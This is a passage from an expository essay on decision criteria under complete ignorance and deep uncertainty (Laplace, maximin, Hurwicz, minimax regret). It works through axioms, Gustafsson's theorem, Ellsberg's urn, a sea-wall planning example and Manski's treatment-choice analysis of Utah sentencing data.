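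Each choice has defenders. Maskin thinks that column duplication captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other condition, which counts against Laplace. Manski, who uses minimax regret in econometrics, is willing to give up row adjunction. He cites an argument by the economist Amartya Sen that obeying an axiom of this kind is not in itself a sound basis for judging a criterion, and he values maximum regret because it measures how much worse decisions become when the true state is unknown. That is a good reason to want to know an act's maximum regret, but a weaker reason to let the addition of an act nobody chooses change the ranking of two others.

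### Gustafsson's theorem

The flood example is a version of the old objection about d'Alembert's three cases. The game theorist Ken Binmore considers this objection fatal to the Laplace criterion, but Gustafsson replies that it would also rule out every plausible rival.

The proof is short and does not use column linearity. In place of strong domination it uses ordinary dominance, which allows ties in some states. The acts (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie by symmetry. Split the second state in two:

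| Act | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If splitting a state makes no difference, the first act still ties with the second. The second ties with the third by symmetry, since they differ only by a swap of states 1 and 2b. Both ties still hold by row adjunction when all three acts are available, so the first act ties with the third by transitivity. But the third act pays the same as the first in two states and more in state 2a, so it dominates the first.

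Every criterion must therefore violate at least one of these five conditions. Laplace's ranking can change when a state is split. Maximin and Hurwicz violate dominance, and minimax regret violates both dominance and row adjunction. Breaking maximin's ties in favour of dominant acts, as Savage did for his own rule, would make its ranking intransitive, because the third act would rank above the first while both still tied with the second.

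Sensitivity to splitting is still a problem, because if the division of states is arbitrary, so is a ranking that depends on it. Gustafsson argues only that anyone who keeps the other four conditions has the same problem. He considers a rule that would separate two states only if some possible act has different outcomes in them, but he expects it to produce an enormous number of states. Spreading the probability equally over an act's distinct outcomes instead of over the states does not help either. The first and third acts both have the outcomes 1 and 2, so they would tie, and dominance would fail again.

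The theorem weakens Binmore's objection, because those who raise it usually also want dominance. It does not answer someone who is prepared to say that the first and third acts are equally good. That is hard to say when the table shows that the third act never yields less than the first and might yield more. It is easier when nobody can list the states. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, study decisions in which people know only the possible outcomes of each act. If one act may yield 4 or 2 and another 3 or 1, the first could yield 2 when the second would have yielded 3, so dominance cannot be used to choose between them. From different axioms, they obtain a result like Arrow and Hurwicz's, in which only the best and worst outcomes matter.

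### Other assumptions about payoffs

Maskin finds it a bit odd that a theory that rejects probabilities relies on utilities derived from gambles with known odds. He also asks what remains if only the order of the payoffs is meaningful. Column linearity and convexity then make no intuitive sense, because they involve adding or averaging payoffs. He keeps symmetry, row adjunction and dominance, and adds the condition that including a state in which all acts have the same payoff makes no difference.

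Only two rules survive, leximin and leximax. Leximin compares the worst payoffs first, then the second worst if those tie, and so on. Leximax does the same starting from the best payoffs. We can exclude leximax by assuming only that the decision maker at least once turns down an act with a higher best payoff than the act chosen. Maskin's proof treats each state as a member of society and each payoff as that person's welfare, so a theorem about social choice applies.

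Leximin ranks the third act in Gustafsson's table above the first, because their worst payoffs are both 1 but their second-worst payoffs are 2 and 1. It therefore satisfies dominance where maximin does not. As with Laplace's rule, however, splitting a state in two can change the ranking. Under leximin (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie, but after the second state is split, (1, 2, 2) beats (2, 1, 1).

The number of states also matters. Mosquera and colleagues show that with infinitely many states, maximin can select an act that is worse than another in every state. For example, one act might pay 1/*s* in state *s* and another 2/*s*, for *s* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Both payoffs approach 0 as *s* grows, so the acts tie under maximin, although the second always pays twice as much. Maximin therefore violates strong domination, which all four criteria satisfy in finite tables.

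Puppe and Schlag find a different gap. Symmetry involves moving payoffs from one state to another, which is possible only if the same payoffs can occur in both. Consider a firm that can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. One plan pays 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another pays 1 and 10. The second plan is the maximin choice. But a firm that ignored the recession and chose the plan with the highest worst payoff in good states would choose the first, and would still satisfy all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. Puppe and Schlag recover the maximin theorem when the ranges of payoffs overlap by adding an axiom that mixing every act with the same certain payoff does not change the ranking. The characterisation of minimax regret also needs overlapping ranges, even though the rule compares payoffs only within a state.

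## From complete ignorance to deep uncertainty

Milnor's axioms conflict, but not all of them concern ignorance. In chapter 13 of their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and Raiffa separated the axioms that express complete ignorance from the rest. On Milnor's list, symmetry between states and column duplication express it, because under them the choice doesn't depend on how the states are labeled or how many times the table lists each one. Axioms such as row adjunction and column linearity concern consistency, and a well-informed person could accept them too.

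Yet the consistency axioms already lead to probabilities. Suppose the trader with the seaside stall finds an act that pays 1 in sun and 0 in rain exactly as good as a certain payoff of *q*. Column linearity lets us subtract *q* from both acts in each state, so (1 − *q*, −*q*) ties with (0, 0). The trader would therefore accept a loss of *q* in rain for a gain of 1 − *q* in sun, and would accept any multiple of that exchange. Trading payoffs between the states at this rate turns an act (*a*, *b*) into a certain payoff of

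*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*,

which is its expected payoff if sun has probability *q*. Luce and Raiffa reach the same conclusion with a weaker condition in place of row adjunction, which, as Maskin notes, is equivalent to one of Chernoff's.

Symmetry then sets *q* at 1/2. If rain is listed twice, symmetry lowers *q* to 1/3, but column duplication requires *q* to stay the same. So for anyone who accepts the consistency axioms, the trouble comes from using both symmetry and column duplication to express complete ignorance.

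Luce and Raiffa pointed out that a decision maker usually has some information about the states, and that even very vague information is a reason to reject the ignorance axioms. Symmetry is one of these axioms and appears in each of Milnor's lists, so the objection undermines the axiomatic case for all four criteria. Luce and Raiffa therefore turned to partial ignorance, where a person knows something about the probabilities but not enough to determine them.

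Suppose the trader knows only that sun is at least as likely as rain. Manski describes two rules for using such information. One is to maximise the lowest average payoff over the probabilities that remain possible, and the other is to minimise the largest average regret over them. Stocking hats guarantees an average payoff of at least 2 and an average regret of at most 1. Any chance of stocking umbrellas would lower the first figure and raise the second. Both rules therefore select hats alone, whereas under complete ignorance both selected a mixture.

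A third way is to put probabilities on the probabilities, as Jamison did in *Bayesian Decisions under Total and Partial Ignorance* (1967). If every chance of sun from 1/2 to 1 is equally credible, the average chance is 3/4, and hats average 3 while umbrellas average 1/2. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally credible, the average is 1/2 and the result is the same as under the Laplace criterion. The method always gives an answer, but it assumes that the remaining chances are equally credible, and the trader had no evidence for that.

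### Does everyone have probabilities?

Savage held that a person whose choices are consistent acts as if they had a probability for every state, however little evidence there is. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, explained that if someone's bets were orderly enough, an observer could work out the probabilities behind them, so many of the economist Frank Knight's "unmeasurable uncertainties" would be measurable.

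Ellsberg doubted that people's bets are always so orderly. In one version of his example, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black had a probability below 1/3. Many would also rather bet on "black or white" than on "red or white", as if black had a probability above 1/3. No single probability for black fits both choices, but caution does, because red and "black or white" have known chances of 1/3 and 2/3, while black might have no chance and "red or white" might have only 1/3.

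Savage saw such a pattern as a mistake to correct. The engine bet was a reason to distrust minimax regret, since the rule settles the bet by a coin toss no matter what a person knows about cars. By 1971, in the preface to the second edition of his book, he was listing minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statisticians who recognise only long-run frequencies.

Savage still found a use for the minimax regret rule where the guaranteed maximum regret is small. A critic might object that, by the cautious person's own probabilities, another act has an expected loss several times smaller than the loss they are guarding against. Savage answered that those probabilities may be too vague to act on, whereas the guarantee is certain. This reply is sensible, but it concedes that a person may not have probabilities precise enough to use.

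One of his examples shows how a small guarantee can arise. Peter is sure that 55 percent of a large electorate voted for a measure, and Paul is sure that only 45 percent did. They must place a joint bet on the result but may first inspect a random sample of 1,001 ballots. If they agree in advance to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample, neither has to persuade the other, and each thinks the chance of losing is about 0.0008, compared with 1/2 if they toss a coin. The engine bet offers no such sample, and the guarantee is worth much less.

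Sinn accepts that people should act on probabilities but complains that Savage's theory does not tell them which ones to use. He argues that under complete ignorance they should treat the states as equally likely, and he defends this rule against an example of Savage's. Someone draws two balls from an urn that contains two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. With those three cases as the states, the probability of one of each is 1/3. If "white then black" and "black then white" count as separate states, it is 1/2. Sinn treats the two ways of dividing the states as equally likely too, which gives 5/12.

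But the same difficulty arises in choosing which divisions to average. A third person could divide the cases into "same colour" and "different colours", which again gives 1/2. Averaging over all three divisions gives 4/9 instead of 5/12, although nobody has learned anything about the urn. Sinn would say that an ignorant person should use whatever divisions they can think of. That gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how many divisions happen to come to mind.

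Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, objects to both positions. Savage's axioms require only that a person's judgments be consistent with one another. In a procedure that Binmore quotes from Luce and Raiffa, a person makes snap judgments, then checks and revises them repeatedly until a consistent set of probabilities emerges. Binmore argues that this works only in a "small world", where the person can consider in advance every piece of information that might turn up. Savage himself called it "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world. One of Binmore's examples of an event outside the small world that experts had examined is the financial crisis of 2007–2008. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz similarly thought that cases with too little evidence for probabilities fell outside Savage's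 theory.

Binmore objects to equal probabilities by asking how someone can be certain of the list of states while knowing nothing about how likely they are. This is a good question, but it also applies to the rival criteria. Because maximin satisfies column duplication, listing a state twice doesn't affect the choice, but omitting a state still can.

Binmore's own proposal gives an event a lower and an upper probability when a person's existing probabilities do not determine a single one. In Ellsberg's urn, white has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. In one version of the proposal, the value of a bet depends on a weighted average of the two. If the person knows nothing about an event, its lower and upper probabilities are 0 and 1, so a bet that pays 1 if the event happens is worth the weight on the upper probability, as under the Hurwicz criterion. The problem of choosing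 α therefore remains, but α matters less as the person learns more.

The experimental evidence does not settle the dispute. Many experiments have confirmed Ellsberg's conjecture, but Binmore and two colleagues found very little aversion to unknown odds when they took care to present the problem as a small world. Binmore thinks the result depends mainly on whether subjects suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw. People who suspect this are playing against an opponent, so caution is reasonable.

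### Simulated scenarios as states

Planners of reservoirs, power grids and coastal defences rarely face complete ignorance, but they often cannot agree on probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation used the term deep uncertainty for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its inputs, or the value of the outcomes. Unlike decision-makers in complete ignorance, these parties may know a great deal about the states, but they may also dispute the payoffs, which Milnor took as given.

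A simulation model can still produce a decision table. Each column is a scenario, which is one combination of values for uncertain inputs such as rainfall and population growth, and each row is a candidate policy. With 20 policies and 1,000 scenarios, analysts run the model 20,000 times to fill the table. In robust decision making, the method associated with the RAND group, they then often compute the regret of each policy in each scenario. They look for a policy whose regret is small in a wide range of scenarios, rather than simply choosing the one with the smallest maximum regret. They then find out what the scenarios in which it does badly have in common, and use this to design a better policy.

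A made-up example of a town choosing a sea wall shows what each criterion is sensitive to. The numbers are costs, including flood damage, so maximin means choosing the wall with the lowest maximum cost.

| Policy | Mild rise | Middling rise | Severe rise | Average cost | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 6 | 12 | 6.3 | 12 | 6 |
| Medium wall | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
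| High wall | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The Laplace criterion and minimax regret select the medium wall, and maximin the high one.

The Laplace choice depends on how analysts sample the scenarios. If seven of ten simulated scenarios have a mild rise, two a middling rise and one a severe rise, the low wall has the lowest average cost, at 3.1. If eight are severe, one is middling and one is mild, the high wall has the lowest average cost, at 6. Analysts often spread their scenarios evenly over the inputs only to cover the whole range. Someone who then averages the results is treating each kind of scenario's share of the sample as its probability, which the sample was not designed to estimate.

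Under maximin, the number of scenarios of each kind makes no difference, but a single extreme scenario can determine the choice. Removing the severe scenario changes the choice from the high wall to the medium one. Suppose the severe scenario stays and the town also considers a storm surge that flows over any of the walls and does damage of 30. Including the wall, the total cost in the surge is 31 with the low wall, 33 with the medium and 36 with the high, so the maximin choice is the low wall. No wall helps against the surge and the low one is the cheapest, so adding a worse danger leads the town to build less protection.

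The surge does not change the minimax regret choice, because the regrets in that scenario are only 0, 2 and 5. This is an advantage in planning, where someone can always think of a catastrophe that no policy would prevent. But adding a policy to the list can change the choice. Suppose someone proposes relocating the harbour district at a cost of 8, of which the national government would refund 6 after a severe rise. The lowest cost in the severe scenario falls from 6 to 2. The largest regrets become 10 for the low wall, 7 for the medium wall, 5 for the high wall and 7 for relocation, so the choice moves from the medium wall to the high one.

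*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) goes further than the earlier example in which an added act changed the choice. It proves that any option with the lowest cost in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a new option with suitable costs. Every wall in the sea wall problem has the lowest cost in some scenario. For example, adding an option that earned 4 after a mild rise and cost 20 otherwise would make the low wall the minimax regret choice.

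The paper also shows more generally that any rule based on regrets is open to this kind of influence unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some probabilities for the scenarios. Averages are not open to it because regret subtracts the same best cost from every policy's cost in a scenario, so the best costs cancel when we compare average regrets. But the parties need probabilities to take an average, and they could not agree on them.

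### Manski on treatment choice

Manski applies minimax regret to the choice between two treatments for a population. One of his examples is the sentencing of young offenders in Utah. Judges had sentenced 11 percent of them to confinement, and 23 percent of that group committed no new offence within two years. Of the other 89 percent, 41 percent committed none. The state could require confinement for everyone or for no one. The data do not show how the offenders would have behaved under the sentence they did not receive, and Manski assumes nothing about it.

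If confinement would have failed for everyone who did not receive it, a policy of confining all offenders would succeed in 0.23 × 0.11, or about 3 percent of cases. If confinement would have worked for all of them, the policy would succeed in 92 percent of cases. The same reasoning gives a much narrower range for the other policy.

| Policy | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Midpoint | Largest regret |
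|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confine everyone | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Confine no one | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Minimax regret selects confinement. Someone who compared only 41 percent with 23 percent would choose no confinement, which would be right if judges had assigned sentences at random. Maximin also selects no confinement, because its worst-case success rate is 0.36, compared with 0.03 for confinement. Hurwicz's criterion selects confinement when α is above about 0.44. The Laplace criterion also selects confinement if every unknown success rate from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely, because confinement has the higher midpoint.

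Confinement does well here largely because judges used it so seldom. Its success rate for the other 89 percent of offenders is unknown and could in principle be 100 percent, so not confining them might forgo a large benefit. A little knowledge would reverse the result. If we could rule out that confinement would keep more than 85 percent of those offenders from a new offence, the largest regret of confining no one would fall to 0.42, below the 0.45 for confining everyone. Many people would accept such a limit, since only 23 percent of the offenders who were confined succeeded, although judges may well have confined the hardest cases. The example is better at showing how the rule works than what Utah should do, especially as the payoff leaves out the harm and cost of confinement.

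If the state could treat similar offenders differently, it could lower the largest regret to 0.25 by confining 55 percent of them. This resembles a mixed act, except that it divides a population instead of tossing one coin for everyone. Manski notes that laws or norms of equal treatment may forbid it.

His case for minimax regret is stronger when the data come from a randomised trial. Suppose an old treatment is known to work for half of patients and a new one might work for none. Any plan that lets doctors adopt the new treatment after a good trial has a worst case below one half, since a worse treatment might do well by luck. Under maximin, doctors therefore keep the old treatment whatever the trial shows, just as the ladder's owner never used the test. When a trial gives both treatments to equally many patients, minimax regret leads roughly to adopting the treatment with the better average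 result, as most people would do anyway.

With unequal groups the rule is harder to work out. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) solves exactly the extreme case in which researchers have tested only one of two treatments. The rule is to use the tested treatment with a probability equal to its success rate in the trial, so 0.7 after seven successes in ten. For other unequal groups, the paper approximates the rule numerically. According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), many different rules can minimise the largest regret when even unlimited data would not reveal which treatment is better, as in Utah.

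Manski also compared two all-or-nothing rules for data like Utah's, using 5,000 simulated samples for each state of nature. Samples ranged from 25 to 100 people, and the share who had received the more common treatment ranged from 50 to 90 percent. The first rule, choosing the treatment with the better record, had a largest regret equal to that share, so as high as 0.9. The second, applying the minimax regret calculation to the sample, had a largest regret of about 0.34 with 25 people and 0.40 with 100. It did worse with more data because chance variation in a small sample makes the choice partly random, which reduces the largest regret. The second rule did better than the first, but the comparison judged both by largest regret, which the second rule aims to keep small.

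Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 on the grounds that an undesirable act should not influence the choice among the others, a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Binmore later endorsed the objection. Manski replies that Chernoff never explained why the principle should hold, and that violating it matters only if it makes someone worse off. A unique minimax regret choice is never dominated, so a planner who makes it does not pass up an act that is at least as good in every state and better in some. This is a fair answer for a doctor choosing from a fixed list of treatments, but it is less reassuring for a town council that suspects someone of proposing the relocation plan just to get the high wall built.
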